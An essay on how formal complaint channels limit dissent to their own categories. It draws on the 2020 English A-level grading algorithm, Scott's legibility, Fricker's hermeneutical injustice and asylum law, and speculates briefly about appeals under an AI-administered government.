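# Formal complaint channels and new moral concepts: the limits of dissent stated in a system's own categories

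## What a formal complaint channel accepts

A formal channel is a procedure through which people may challenge a decision or a rule and receive a binding or reasoned answer. Examples include exam appeals, tax tribunals and ombudsmen. Every channel has an official vocabulary of categories that its staff use to record and decide complaints, such as the grounds of appeal in a regulation or the boxes on a form. Complaints that fit a category get an answer, but those that fit none may not, however serious they are. People who suffer a wrong that nobody has yet named are in the worst position, because they cannot say which category is missing.

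### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of Covid-19, including A levels, on which most school-leavers' university places depend. Ofqual, the regulator of qualifications in England, had to produce grades without exams, and described its method in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). For each student in each subject, teachers had to supply a "centre assessment grade", meaning the grade the student would most probably have got in the exam (a "centre" is a school or college), and a place in a rank order.

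Awarding the teachers' grades unaltered would have raised the share of A* grades, the top mark, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Gavin Williamson, the Education Secretary, had already directed Ofqual on 31 March to keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years, as far as possible. So Ofqual designed a standardisation model, and the exam boards ran it. For each subject in each school, the boards took the distribution of past students' grades and shifted it up or down if this year's students had better or worse earlier results than their predecessors. They then assigned the resulting grades to students in the teachers' rank order.

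If a school's history predicted two A grades in a class of thirty, the first two students in the rank order got them, even if the teacher had recommended five students for an A. The boards gave the teachers' own grades more weight only where there were fewer than about 15 students. Ofqual also ignored any upward or downward trend in a school's results, because past trends had proved too unstable to predict from.

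An objective is what people set an administering system to achieve, stated as measured quantities and their relative importance. Ofqual came close to publishing one. The first of its five aims was to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved. Others included using a common approach for as many students as possible and protecting students from systematic disadvantage. The last was transparency, which Ofqual expressly ranked below the rest. It chose from about a dozen candidate models, picking the one that predicted grades most accurately without systematic effects on groups that equality law protects. National standards held roughly steady, as the minister had asked, with the share of A-level grades at A or above rising by 2.4 percentage points.

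Results came out on 13 August. Of 718,276 A-level grades, 39.1% were lower than the teacher's grade: 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more. Another 58.7% matched the teacher's grade, and 2.2% were higher.

Only the school could appeal a grade that a student thought was wrong. Ofqual's *Extraordinary regulatory framework* (2020) gave schools three grounds for appeal: a procedural failing, the use of the wrong data, and an administrative error in issuing the result. Ofqual had considered allowing appeals about "the operation or outcome" of the model, but announced in June, in *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020), that it would not. The official *Student guide to post-16 qualifications results* (2020), updated in late July, tells students who disagree with the model and think their result is wrong that their school cannot appeal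 on that basis, and that they may sit the exam in the autumn.

By results day the grounds for appeal had widened slightly. Under the *Student guide to appeals and malpractice or maladministration complaints* (2020), a school could argue that its past results were an unreliable basis for predicting this year's. The examples included a single-sex school that had gone co-educational, a fire or flood that had spoiled one year's results, and unusually able students whose grades fell outside the school's usual pattern. The think tank HEPI warned in *A-Levels 2020* (2020) that this last test might be too hard for most schools to meet. A student who suspected a teacher of bias could allege malpractice, which the guide distinguished from an appeal.

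The July guide's stated reason for not accepting "the method is unjust" as a ground of appeal was that standardisation keeps grades comparable between schools. This argument for the objective also served as the reason for not hearing arguments against it. The division of labour probably mattered too. Exam boards decided the appeals, but Ofqual had designed the model and the minister had asked for the familiar distribution of grades, so a board that agreed with the complaint could not have acted on it. The grades also depended on one another. Ofqual refused appeals against a student's place in the rank order partly because one student's success would have hurt others. An appeal against the method raises a similar difficulty on a larger scale, because an objection that is valid for one school is valid for nearly all of them.

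Students raised the objection elsewhere. On 14 August, Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old student, threatened legal action through the law firm Leigh Day and the campaign group Foxglove, according to Leigh Day's *Government announces u-turn over A-level grading* (2020). Two days later, about 300 students demonstrated in Westminster. Many of them told reporters that the algorithm had unfairly penalised students from poorer backgrounds, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Hundreds of A-level students protest over results downgrades* (2020). One protester, who had grown up in care, had been downgraded from A*AA to BCC and had lost a scholarship to study medicine.

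By then the policy was losing support inside Ofqual. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, described that weekend to MPs in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020). Williamson had promised a new kind of appeal based on mock exams. Ofqual published criteria for it on the Saturday afternoon and withdrew them that night after the minister objected. Taylor's board foresaw that the new appeal could in effect give 85% or 90% of candidates their teachers' grades, while the few who had no access to it would be left without them. The board abandoned the model on the Sunday evening.

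The next day, Taylor apologised in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (2020) and announced that each student would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade. In the government's announcement, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* (2020), Williamson conceded "more inconsistency and unfairness than can be reasonably resolved through an appeals process". It is hard to say how much the demonstrations contributed. Taylor's evidence focuses on the confusion over mock exams, and the government's announcement focuses on lost confidence. Neither attributes the change to a successful appeal. Ofqual's *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020) then narrowed the appeals procedure, so that schools could appeal only over administrative errors in the grades or rankings they had sent in.

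### Four complaints

People who challenge an official decision may be claiming any of four things, and the events of 2020 supply examples of three.

| The claim | Example from 2020 | Route on results day |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is wrong | The exam board used the wrong data for a school | Appeal by the school |
| Someone misapplied a rule | The exam board departed from its own procedure | Appeal by the school |
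| The objective weighs things wrongly | A student's own record should count for more than the school's past results | No appeal; a lawyer's letter, the press, the street |
| The objective lacks a concept for the wrong | None; the critics relied on fairness, which everyone understood | No category to put it in |

Formal channels routinely handle complaints about facts and rules. The official takes the existing standard as given and compares the case with it. A driver who contests a parking fine can show that the car was somewhere else or that the warden misread the permit, and the adjudicator can cancel the fine without deciding whether the street should have parking charges. The remedy changes one decision but not the institution's objective, which is why institutions can offer it to everyone.

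The Ofqual complaint was about how to weigh two kinds of fairness. Taylor gave the House of Commons Education Committee the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them have a bad day and get a B, so a model that awards 800 As gets the total right. But nobody had sat an exam, and the model still gives a B to 200 students who could reasonably think of themselves as A-grade students. The students wanted fairness to each person, while Ofqual, Taylor said, had been working with ideas of fairness "across a whole population". Their disagreement did not arise from an error in the data or the procedure. Ofqual admitted this in a statement quoted in Civil Service World's *A-Level row*, which said the approach had lost public confidence even where it was "operating exactly as we had intended".

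Everyone involved also had the concept of fairness, which appears throughout Ofqual's own papers. When MPs and officials argued over poorer students, both sides understood why the numbers mattered. The committee's chair cited a gap between teachers' grades and final grades, at grade C and above, of 10.42 percentage points for students of lower socio-economic status and 8.34 for those of higher status. Ofqual had answered in *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) that the pattern was reversed at A and A*, where better-off students lost more. People could not object to the method in an exam appeal, but they could in a petition. One petition submitted to UK Parliament said in ordinary words that the postcode of your birth and the school you went to should not decide whether you get a chance of university. The petitions staff rejected it only because the government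 had already announced the change it asked for.

Formal channels do sometimes hear complaints about how an institution weighs its aims. Ofqual consulted on its aims in the spring, and 54% of respondents agreed with giving statistical expectations more weight than teachers' grades. Respondents had a real chance to object, but nobody had yet seen a result, and they were commenting on aims that Ofqual had drafted. The extra ground of appeal in August allowed slightly more objections, provided that the school restated its objection as a claim about unrepresentative data. People mostly take disputes over what an institution should value, and how much, to ministers, legislatures and elections, and some protest in the street when they lose patience with those.

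The remaining kind of complaint is the hardest to describe because the person making it has no agreed word for what is wrong. A new moral concept names a wrong that existing categories do not cover, as "sexual harassment" did in 1975. Before such a concept exists, a person may know that something bad has happened but be able to enter only the nearest available category on the form, which may fit poorly. An official can disagree with a complaint that "this method gives too little weight to individual merit", but will probably file an account of an unnamed wrong under something else or reject it as outside the grounds. Either way, the records will not show that a complaint of that sort was made. The two kinds of complaint are not always easy to tell apart in practice. Someone may write "unfair" because it is the closest available word for a different wrong, possibly without either the writer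 or the official realising it.

### A government with a stated objective

Ofqual used a fairly simple statistical model for one task in one summer. A government administered by an AI system with a stated objective would extend the arrangement to most of what a state does. People would list what they want, such as longer lives, higher incomes and less crime, and give each goal a measure and a weight. The system would then allocate housing, set benefits, grant permits and direct inspections to get the highest overall score it could. No state has gone that far, and the idea is useful mainly as a limiting case.

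Such a government would need a challenge procedure, which would probably share the objective's categories for practical reasons. The system would compute its decisions from recorded quantities, so the obvious way for a complaint to change a decision would be to correct one of those quantities or show that the computation had broken the rules. The same designers would probably write both the objective and the challenge procedure, just as the minister's 2020 direction to Ofqual covered both the grading method and the appeals process. If the system also ran the complaints office, it would presumably measure the office's performance by the same objective. This isn't inevitable, since designers could add a box for free text or a panel of citizens with power over the weights. But they would have to choose to do so, and also decide what the system must do with what people wrote.

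The students of 2020 could also appeal outside the procedure to a minister who could drop the model over a weekend and who already knew what "unfair" meant. People with a grievance against an AI-administered government might have neither advantage. The question is then whether a concept that the system lacks can enter through the system's own procedure.

Most of the terms people use to discuss that question come from two writers. The political scientist James C. Scott used "legibility" to mean the simplified, standardised form in which a state can see and administer people and places. The philosopher Miranda Fricker used "hermeneutical injustice" to mean the unfair disadvantage people face when they cannot make an important experience understood because there are no shared concepts for it.

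## How official records limit what can be complained about

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott began by asking why states have so often been hostile to people who move around, such as nomads, vagrants and runaway slaves. He concluded that officials cannot easily tax, conscript or police people they cannot find. He came to see permanent surnames, land surveys, standard weights and national languages as solutions to the same problem. Each replaced a local practice that only insiders understood with a uniform one that a distant official could follow on paper.

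The process has roughly five steps. Officials pick the few features that matter for their purpose, which before the nineteenth century usually meant taxes, soldiers and political control. They settle on a common unit for measuring them and assign each tree, field or person to a class. Then they add up the cases, which can reveal things nobody knew before, such as how many men in the kingdom are between 18 and 35. Finally, they act on the totals, which tends to make the world more like the record.

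### Trees and fields

Scott's model case is the scientific forestry that officials in Prussia and Saxony developed between about 1765 and 1800, when they feared a wood shortage. Rulers mainly wanted to know how much revenue their timber would bring in each year. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made the first attempt at precise measurement. His assistants walked abreast through a sample plot and marked every tree with a nail, using a different colour for each of five sizes. He subtracted the nails left over from the number they had started with to find how many trees of each size the plot held. Mathematicians then calculated the saleable wood in a standard tree of each size, and foresters used the resulting tables to estimate the yield of a whole forest.

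The foresters then grew forests to suit the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows of trees the same age. The first crop, which could take eighty years to mature, made a great deal of money. The second grew much less well because the foresters had removed the dead wood, insects and birds that helped maintain the soil. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce.

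Villagers also lost the grazing, thatch, bedding, fruit and medicines that the old forest had given them, but the tables had no column for any of these. The fall in timber eventually showed up in the foresters' own figures because they measured timber, but nobody could have tracked the decline in villagers' grazing the same way. Officials did notice when people went on collecting firewood and pasturing animals in the new forests, but they treated this as poaching, so needs they had left out of the record entered it as offences.

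The second case is the cadastral map, a plan of every parcel of land in a district that links each parcel to the owner who pays tax on it. The survey for a Dutch land tax in 1807 required all surveyors to use the same measurements and the same scale, 1:2,880. Such a map shows boundaries and leaves the inside of each parcel blank. Tax officials might then add a soil class, an average yield and the main commercial use. A field they listed as wheat might also supply a household with straw for bedding, leftover grain, rabbits and mushrooms. According to Scott, officials generally knew this but left it out to keep the formula simple.

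Naming one owner per parcel had larger effects. Under the "permanent settlement" in colonial India, the people who paid the land tax became full owners who could sell the land or leave it to their heirs. No such owners had existed before, and millions of cultivators, tenants and labourers lost customary rights to use the land. In the Mekong Delta, Vietnamese clerks who understood the French colonial paperwork sometimes became landlords of whole villages, whose inhabitants thought they had cleared common land. These records described a system of ownership that did not yet exist, and courts and police then enforced it. Enforcement didn't always succeed. Some Russian peasants, told to merge their scattered strips of land into single farms, registered the merger but kept farming the strips.

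### What an appeal form inherits

Scott says little about appeals, but his account implies that official records limit them. He observes that there are "virtually no other facts for the state" than those in its standard documents. Someone defending a claim to land normally has to produce a deed before a tribunal that exists to examine deeds. A villager who has gathered firewood on the land for forty years has no deed, and she cannot point to a mistake in the register because it has no place to record firewood gathering.

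An appeal form usually covers the same items as the original record, because whoever handles the appeal has to compare the two. If officials never recorded something, there is no entry to correct, no earlier figure to measure a loss against, and no running total that would reveal thousands of people losing the same thing.

Even an accurate record can have this effect. Scott imagines a farmer who says that his plot yields between four and seven baskets of rice. A ten-year average of 5.6 baskets looks more exact but is less informative about the bad years, which are what a poor family worries about. Suppose the tax office assesses the farmer on the average. In a four-basket year he cannot pay, but if he appeals, the office will tell him that 5.6 is correct. He objects to a fixed tax on an unsteady harvest, and the register doesn't record how much his harvest varies. Scott thinks this mismatch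 helps explain much of the long history of rural tax revolts in early modern Europe.

The language of the record can also exclude people. French officials insisted that wills, contracts and deeds be written in French so that an official from Paris could read them. By the late nineteenth century, petitions and court cases had to be in French too. People in Brittany or Occitanie who did not speak it needed a lawyer, teacher or clerk to complain on their behalf.

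Some complaint channels can consider more than the official record. A court can hear witnesses, and a conscientious caseworker can ask about what the form leaves out. Records probably limit complaints most where a clerk or computer program can only check the form against the record.

### Local knowledge and organised opposition

The people who live under a scheme are often the first to notice that it is going wrong, but what they know may be hard to enter in an official record. Scott uses the Greek word *métis* for practical knowledge that comes only from experience. He borrows an example from erosion control in Japan, where a forest engineer would build a small dam or two, wait to see how the valley changed, and only then decide what to do next. Organisations also depend on this kind of knowledge. In a work-to-rule strike, workers do exactly what the rulebook requires, and production almost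 stops because the job relies on habits and improvisations that nobody wrote down.

Scott does not claim that local knowledge is always benign. He accepts that it often goes along with domination and monopoly. He also regards official records as ordinary tools of government, which welfare states need as much as despots do. For the worst episodes of state planning, among them Soviet collectivisation, China's Great Leap Forward and the forced resettlement of villagers in Tanzania, he gives four conditions and holds that a full disaster needs all of them:

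- The state has simplified nature and society enough to reorganise them on a large scale.
- Its planners hold a "high-modernist" ideology, meaning an uncritical faith that experts can redesign social life on scientific lines.
- An authoritarian government is willing to use its full force to carry out the plans.
- Civil society, the organised life of citizens outside the state, is too weak to resist. War, revolution and economic collapse can all weaken it in this way, and so at times did late colonial rule.

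The last condition matters most for complaints, because organised citizens can press an objection that the official form has no room for. Scott writes that planners in parliamentary countries could also be high modernists, but that they had to negotiate with such citizens, which could lead to reform. The English students of 2020 had newspapers, lawyers and a minister who answered to Parliament. Without those, they could have objected only through the appeals procedure.

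Scott chose his cases because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often large plans fail, or whether stronger opposition would have prevented these failures. They do suggest that a narrow list of permitted grounds for complaint may do little harm in countries where people can also strike, publish and vote, but could do a great deal where they can't.

### The "other" box

Form designers know that their categories will not cover everything, so they often add a residual one, such as "other" or "none of the above". In *Sorting Things Out*, a book on classification, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star (1999) note that the categories people live by are "ordinarily invisible" to them. They argue that every category favours one point of view and silences another. They think this is unavoidable but still call it an ethical choice.

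*Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) examines what ends up in leftover categories and why. The official list of occupations for Australia and New Zealand had 77 categories labelled "not elsewhere classified", and statisticians put a job in one of them if too few people did it. Star points out that this rule makes "Prime Minister" a residual occupation. This causes little trouble in employment statistics, but a health service that applied the same rule would put a few cases of bubonic plague in a leftover category.

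An "other" box lets someone with an unnamed grievance put something on file, but it groups that grievance with unrelated ones. Star observes that "none of the above" can cover things that are undiscovered, shameful or unspeakable, and that people refuse to answer a question for reasons ranging from fear to not understanding it. A clerk who only counts the ticks gets a single number for all of these cases, and can't tell that two people have the same unnamed problem without reading what they wrote.

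The early history of AIDS shows both how a residual class can hide a pattern and how officials can detect one. In the late 1970s, Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer previously found mostly in elderly men of Jewish or Eastern European descent, began to appear in younger, otherwise healthy men in San Francisco. One of the first names for the new condition was "gay-related immune deficiency". According to Star, patients who didn't fit that name, such as people who had received blood transfusions, remained unclassified for several years. Scott credits the US Center for Disease Control with identifying AIDS, Legionnaires' disease and toxic shock syndrome through its network of sample hospitals.

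The two accounts are compatible. Central reporting brought together cases that would have puzzled any single doctor, but the pattern became visible because people were looking for cases that did not fit. Even then, their first category was too narrow. Star asks what it would have been like to be a lone teenager with Kaposi's sarcoma in 1979, and contrasts this with being one of 20 million "others", who might start a social movement. A complaints office with an "other" box may hold the evidence that would connect such people, but they won't learn of one another unless somebody compares the entries and tells them.

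### What people say to officials

Even a complaint that fits the form may leave out most of what the writer thinks. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott called what people say openly in front of the powerful the "public transcript", and what they say out of the powerful's hearing the "hidden transcript". Diggit Magazine's *Hidden transcripts* explains that when most people seem to agree with the ruling ideas, they may be pretending because it is safer. Chantraine (2008), in *Dans le dos du pouvoir*, infers that people living under tyranny do not necessarily believe the official ideology. Often they keep quiet in public and resist when nobody in authority is looking.

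A complaint addressed to an official belongs to the public transcript, since the official will read it and can often find out who sent it. A tenant may report a broken boiler to the housing office but leave out what everyone in the building says about the manager, partly out of fear and partly because most complaint forms go to a stranger. In The Conversation's interview *When the revolution becomes the state it becomes my enemy again*, Scott compared hidden transcripts to everyday politeness and said that people reveal what they really think only gradually, as they come to trust one another.

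In one of the petitions that French commoners drew up before the Revolution of 1789, petitioners from Brittany beg the king and his family for help against "tyrants" and declare their sincere desire for "one king, one law, one weight, and one measure". They may have meant every word, but people who privately blamed the king would have had good reason to write the same thing.

A small number of polite complaints is weak evidence that people are content, and it isn't evidence of secret anger either. An observer who treats every silence as a sign of rebellion can never be proved wrong. The only reliable way to tell is to find out what people say when they feel safe, which an official who sees only the complaints file cannot do.

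### Being recorded as a source of claims

The Breton petition also points to the best objection to this argument, because in it ordinary people asked the state for a standard measure, one of Scott's own examples of legibility. French peasants often owed their lord a fixed number of baskets of grain. Custom made it hard for him to raise the number, but he could enlarge the basket or insist on heaped baskets rather than level ones, which could increase the rent by 25 percent. Without an agreed bushel, a peasant could hardly prove that anyone had cheated him. The medievalist Witold Kula, whose figures Scott uses, estimates that the bushel for collecting the main feudal rent grew by a third between 1674 and 1716. Commoners' lists of grievances consistently called for equal measures, while those of the clergy and nobility did not mention the subject.

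The same is true of birth registration today. Worldwide, 77% of children under five have had their births registered, up from 75% in 2019, but 150 million have not, according to UNICEF's *Birth registration steadily increases worldwide, but 150 million children still ‘invisible’* (2024). UNESCAP's *Policy Solutions Report* (2025) treats registration as a basis for child protection and for fair access to healthcare, education and social protection. A girl who is too young to marry is far worse off with no record than with a crude one, because a record of her birth lets her prove her age.

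People usually need to be on record before they can claim anything from a state, and standard categories can protect the weak from local bullies. Keeping people unregistered in order to help them would therefore do them a disservice. But registration helps with claims that the state already recognises. A birth certificate can show that a school wrongly turned a child away, but it doesn't help a child whom the school mistreats in a way that no rule describes.

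Registration does not always enable people to make even the claims the state recognises. UNICEF reports that more than 50 million children whose births are on record have no certificate, so their families cannot show proof of registration. Whoever controls the records can also use them for their own purposes. In May 1941, the city statistics office of Nazi-occupied Amsterdam used the Netherlands' unusually complete population registry to map the city's Jewish population, with one dot for every ten people. The map helped to guide the round-up of the city's Jews, and the Nazis eventually deported 65,000 of them. Scott comments that the same information could in principle have been used to feed them.

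### Categories learned from data

People chose and wrote down the categories discussed so far. Machine-learning systems can instead form categories by finding patterns in large amounts of data, so they might seem able to pick up what officials overlooked. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) agree that learned categories discard less information than bureaucratic ones and can adapt as behaviour changes. Netflix, for example, sorts its viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities", and one viewer's odd tastes might in principle create a new one.

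They worry that people may be unable to challenge categories that a machine has learned. A person who knows how an institution has classified her can dispute the category or her place in it, and officials sometimes change their categories as a result. Learned categories may not match anything people have a word for, and even the engineers who build the systems often can't explain them. The system still adjusts to people, but by tracking their behaviour and reclassifying them without their knowledge, so nobody has to make or answer an argument.

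Farrell and Fourcade illustrate the change with consumer credit in the United States. Until the 1970s, lenders openly used sex, race and marital status, and they marked off poor, mainly Black neighbourhoods as bad risks, a practice called redlining. This injustice was visible on a map. After the law banned such discrimination, lenders turned to individual credit scores, and some later systems have even used the average battery level of the applicant's phone. Racial disparities can persist in these scores but are harder to see. People whose phones often run low are also unlikely to discover that they share a grievance.

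A learned category can capture the effects of a wrong without anyone recognising the wrong. Suppose a system that predicts resignations finds that young women under certain managers leave early. The pattern is real, and official forms might not have recorded it. But if the system's designers have set it to reduce the cost of turnover, the employer may use the pattern to avoid hiring young women. Farrell and Fourcade make a related point about platform companies, whose business priorities determine the weighted goals their algorithms maximise.

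Their essay relies on examples, mostly commercial ones, and does not measure whether people contest learned categories less often than official ones. Janeway (2023), in *High-Tech Modernism*, replies that the concept seems designed for advanced and more or less liberal economies and should take more account of the limits of machine learning. Governments may also differ from lenders and film services, because the law often requires them to give reasons for their decisions. An official who has to explain a refusal needs a category that the applicant can understand and therefore dispute.

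## How a complaint fails when its concept is missing, unfamiliar or refused

An official can act on an applicant's complaint only if he understands the words she uses for it. Fricker's theory of hermeneutical injustice ("hermeneutical" means "relating to interpretation") covers people who have no words for their complaint. Her critics have since described several other ways such an exchange can fail.

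### Fricker's definition

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Fricker defined hermeneutical injustice as "having some significant area of one's social experience obscured from collective understanding" because of hermeneutical marginalisation, in words that Clanchy (2023) quotes in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*. The definition has three parts:

- The experience is significant, meaning that the person has an interest in understanding it or in making someone else understand it.
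- There is a gap in the society's shared concepts where a name for the experience should be.
- The gap exists at least partly because the person's group has little or no say in the practices that produce and spread concepts, such as journalism, politics, academia and law.

The failure is unjust rather than unlucky because the group has been excluded. A patient whose disease no doctor has yet identified also struggles to explain herself, but usually nobody has wronged her. Fricker reasons that people try hardest to understand things when doing so benefits them, so if women had had more influence over law and journalism, the wrongs they suffer would probably have been named sooner. Her best-known example is Carmita Wood, an American office worker who in 1974 could not explain to a benefits official why a professor's behaviour had driven her from her job.

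Clanchy points out that Fricker was not the first to see the problem. In 1892, Anna Julia Cooper blamed white men's dominance of intellectual life for inaccurate and unfair accounts of Black women's condition.

Fricker's 2007 definition describes the state of a whole society, whereas a complaint passes between particular people. Clanchy (2026), in *Against hermeneutical gatekeeping*, restates the idea for two people, A and B. A suffers a hermeneutical injustice if and only if:

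1. A has an interest in B finding something about A intelligible.
2. That interest goes unmet because the concepts available to A for explaining it to B are at best ill-fitting, and hermeneutical marginalisation is at least part of the reason.

A concept is "available" in this sense if A and B both know it. Fricker had set a stricter condition, that "just about anyone can draw upon" it. But two specialists can understand each other using a term hardly anyone else knows. Availability therefore depends on the listener, so a tenant may be able to use a concept with her neighbours but not with the housing office.

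Clanchy adopts the philosopher Rachel Fraser's account of "ill-fitting" concepts, on which a concept fits badly if a hearer is likely to make wrong inferences to or from sentences that contain it. Suppose a juror hears that a woman did not physically resist and concludes that nobody raped her. The word "rape" is then ill-fitting for her in that courtroom, although everyone there knows the word. Clanchy finds another example in Ken Loach's film *I, Daniel Blake*, in which a carpenter recovering from a heart attack applies for a sickness benefit. The assessor asks whether he can walk unaided, lift his arms above his head and dial a telephone number. He can, so she decides that he is fit to work.

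In a formal channel, the rules settle many of these inferences in advance. A benefits officer who reads "left for personal reasons" may have to refuse the claim even if he suspects that something bad happened, because the regulations exclude anyone who resigned voluntarily. In ordinary conversation, a sympathetic listener can ask what the speaker means and think again, so people can stretch everyday words further than official terms.

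### Four ways to be misunderstood

Philosophers writing since 2007 have described at least four different failures.

| What goes wrong | Does the complainant have the concept? | Does the institution have it? | What might repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has named the wrong | No | No | People with the same experience compare notes and name it |
| Only the complainant's community has a name for it | Yes | No | The institution learns the concept |
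| The institution refuses the concept | Yes | It could, but will not learn or use it | Outside pressure, or a different decision-maker |
| A distorting concept takes its place | Yes | Yes, but it applies another one | People discredit the distorting concept |

Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, recounts one of Fricker's examples of an unnamed condition. Wendy Sanford became depressed after having a child in the 1960s, before the concept of postnatal depression had emerged. She came to understand what was wrong during a 45-minute discussion in a women's group. Better-trained officials could not have solved her problem, because she had no concept to teach them, but they might have helped a little by listening well. Fricker wants hearers to notice when a speaker is struggling because she lacks the words, and to give her more credence because of it. A caseworker with this habit might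 write "could not explain, worth following up" instead of "no grounds".

In other cases, which Trystan Goetze calls "hermeneutical dissent", a community has the concept but outsiders don't. Disabled activists, for example, developed the idea of disability pride while most people still associated disability with tragedy and shame. Critics such as Rebecca Mason and José Medina objected that Fricker had failed to distinguish what a whole society understands from what a group within it understands. In 2016 Fricker clarified that by shared concepts she meant those that nearly everyone can use, so a group can also have concepts of its own. In these cases the complainant already understands her experience, but the institution needs to learn the concept. It could hire people who already know it, and Clanchy suggests that misunderstandings are less likely when the official belongs to the same social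 group as the applicant.

Gaile Pohlhaus introduced the term "willful hermeneutical ignorance" for when people in dominant positions refuse to take up concepts that a marginalised group has developed. Kristie Dotson built on this with contributory injustice, in which someone keeps using prejudiced concepts when the group has already worked out better ones. Clanchy notes that members of a group can hold prominent posts in law, journalism and politics and still meet this refusal, so Fricker's long-term remedy of ending their exclusion might not be enough. Dotson's remedy is to get the people who refuse these concepts to enter into the marginalised group's way of seeing the world, which she admits is often difficult.

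It is also difficult to prove that an official is refusing to understand. Clanchy once thought that non-binary patients had trouble with doctors at English gender clinics because non-binary people were excluded from public life. Clanchy now thinks the doctors' refusal to learn is the more likely cause, because non-binary people have become much more prominent and specialists ought to be educating themselves. This argument infers a motive from how easy the concept has become to learn, so it could be wrong about any particular doctor. An official may also understand the concept and pretend not to, in order to turn down more claims. Clanchy accepts that the assessor in Loach's film might be doing this, which would make the carpenter's treatment a different kind of injustice. Some officials will have learned the concept, then considered and rejected it for good reasons. New moral concepts can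 be mistaken, and a complainant who has just lost is in a poor position to judge whether her own concept was.

Falbo adds the case of a concept that everybody knows but some people fail to apply. A court convicted Brock Turner, a student athlete at Stanford, of sexually assaulting Chanel Miller while she was unconscious. His father wrote to the judge about his swimming, and a friend wrote that he was not a monster. The judge sentenced him to six months in jail, and he served three. Falbo argues that the image of the "golden boy", who can do no wrong, stopped many people from thinking of Turner as a rapist. The common picture of rapists as strangers and monsters made this easier. She compares the people who failed to apply the concept to Turner to someone who knows what fruit is but does not realise that an avocado is one.

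The court did convict Turner, so the golden-boy image can have had only a partial effect, and that effect is hard to distinguish from ordinary favouritism. But a misleading category can take the place of a better one. Anyone who wanted Prussian officials to recognise the villagers' need for firewood would first have had to get them to stop using the word "poaching". Falbo thinks such changes usually take a social movement. Her examples include the campaign for same-sex marriage, which got people to apply the existing concept of marriage to couples it had left out.

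The complainant lacks a concept she needs only when nobody has named the wrong. In the other three cases, she knows what happened and can explain it to people who share her concepts. Complaints offices tend to help the complainant with guidance notes, helplines and simpler forms, but these do little good if the difficulty lies with the office.

### Why a stranger has to understand

People leave many experiences unexplained and come to no harm. Clanchy argues that people need officials to understand them because officials often control something they need. In what Clanchy calls hermeneutical gatekeeping, B can give A access to a good, but will do so only if A first makes something about herself intelligible to B. This is similar to making people pay or wait for a good. A lack of shared concepts would matter less if people did not have to explain themselves to get an income or medical care,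 just as unfair poverty would matter less if they did not have to pay for food and housing.

The explanation can be a burden even for those who succeed. To get hormones or surgery from the National Health Service in England, a trans patient must first satisfy two psychiatrically trained doctors at separate appointments. The doctors ask about the patient's feelings and relationship with their body, and often about sexual fantasies. Clanchy's thesis argues that people can also have an interest in others not understanding certain things about them, and a patient might understandably have preferred to keep some of this private.

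Formal complaint channels are designed to restrict access to remedies, such as a corrected grade or a payment. Staff grant a remedy only to people who establish a case under one of the permitted grounds. Someone whose friend doesn't understand a grievance can try another friend, but usually only one tribunal has the power to put things right.

Clanchy also uses gatekeeping to answer an objection from the philosopher David Ludwig, who worries that work on epistemic injustice (wrongs done to people as knowers) distracts from material justice. Attention is limited, and acknowledging people's experiences costs an institution less than giving them money, so campaigners who ask for both may get only the acknowledgement. In the title of his paper, Ludwig imagines telling someone who can't afford rent that she can have "epistemic compensation" instead.

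Clanchy replies that the two kinds of justice overlap wherever someone must be intelligible to get a material good. A claimant whom the benefits office misunderstands loses her income, so people who care only about incomes still have a reason to care about the misunderstanding. This seems right, but it covers only goods of that kind, and Clanchy claims no more. Ludwig could also point out that Clanchy's favoured remedies, such as a universal basic income, are material ones that people can support without any theory of concepts. The theory adds an account of who is likely to lose out. A count of rejected claims would show how many people the office turned away, but not that many of them had described their lives in terms its staff did not share.

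### Asylum and the open-ended ground

Asylum law shows how gatekeeping works when one of the listed grounds is open-ended. Under the 1951 UN Refugee Convention, a refugee is someone outside her own country with a well-founded fear of persecution for one of five reasons: race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group, or political opinion. The United States adopted this definition in the Refugee Act of 1980. An applicant must therefore convince a judge that she is in danger and that the reason is on the list.

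The list does not mention sex. Women who fear violence because they are women have mostly had to rely on "particular social group", the list's catch-all category. One federal appeals court said that the phrase, read as broadly as possible, is "almost completely open-ended".

Applicants can struggle to prove that they belong to a group even when the group itself is accepted. The legal scholar Sara McKinnon, whose work Clanchy cites, describes lesbian applicants who had difficulty convincing judges of their sexuality because they had once been married to men or had come to think of themselves as lesbian later in life. McKinnon argues that the judges based their idea of gay people mainly on gay men. The concept these women needed was available, but the judges drew the wrong inferences from it.

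The Board of Immigration Appeals, the highest administrative immigration tribunal in the United States, has a three-part test for whether a group counts. Members must share a characteristic they cannot change, the group must have clear boundaries, and the society in question must see its members as a group. In July 2025, the Board applied this test to a woman from El Salvador in *Matter of K-E-S-G-*. According to Just Security's *In Immigration Decision K-E-S-G-, a Break with Precedent Turns Back the Clock*, MS-13 gang members had terrorised her to make her submit to them sexually, and the police had refused to help.

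The Board found her account credible and agreed that people cannot change their sex, but it held that "Salvadoran women" was too broad a group because it included women of every age, class and way of life. The Board reasoned that accepting the group would in effect add sex to the list of grounds, which Congress and the Convention's drafters could have done if they had wanted to.

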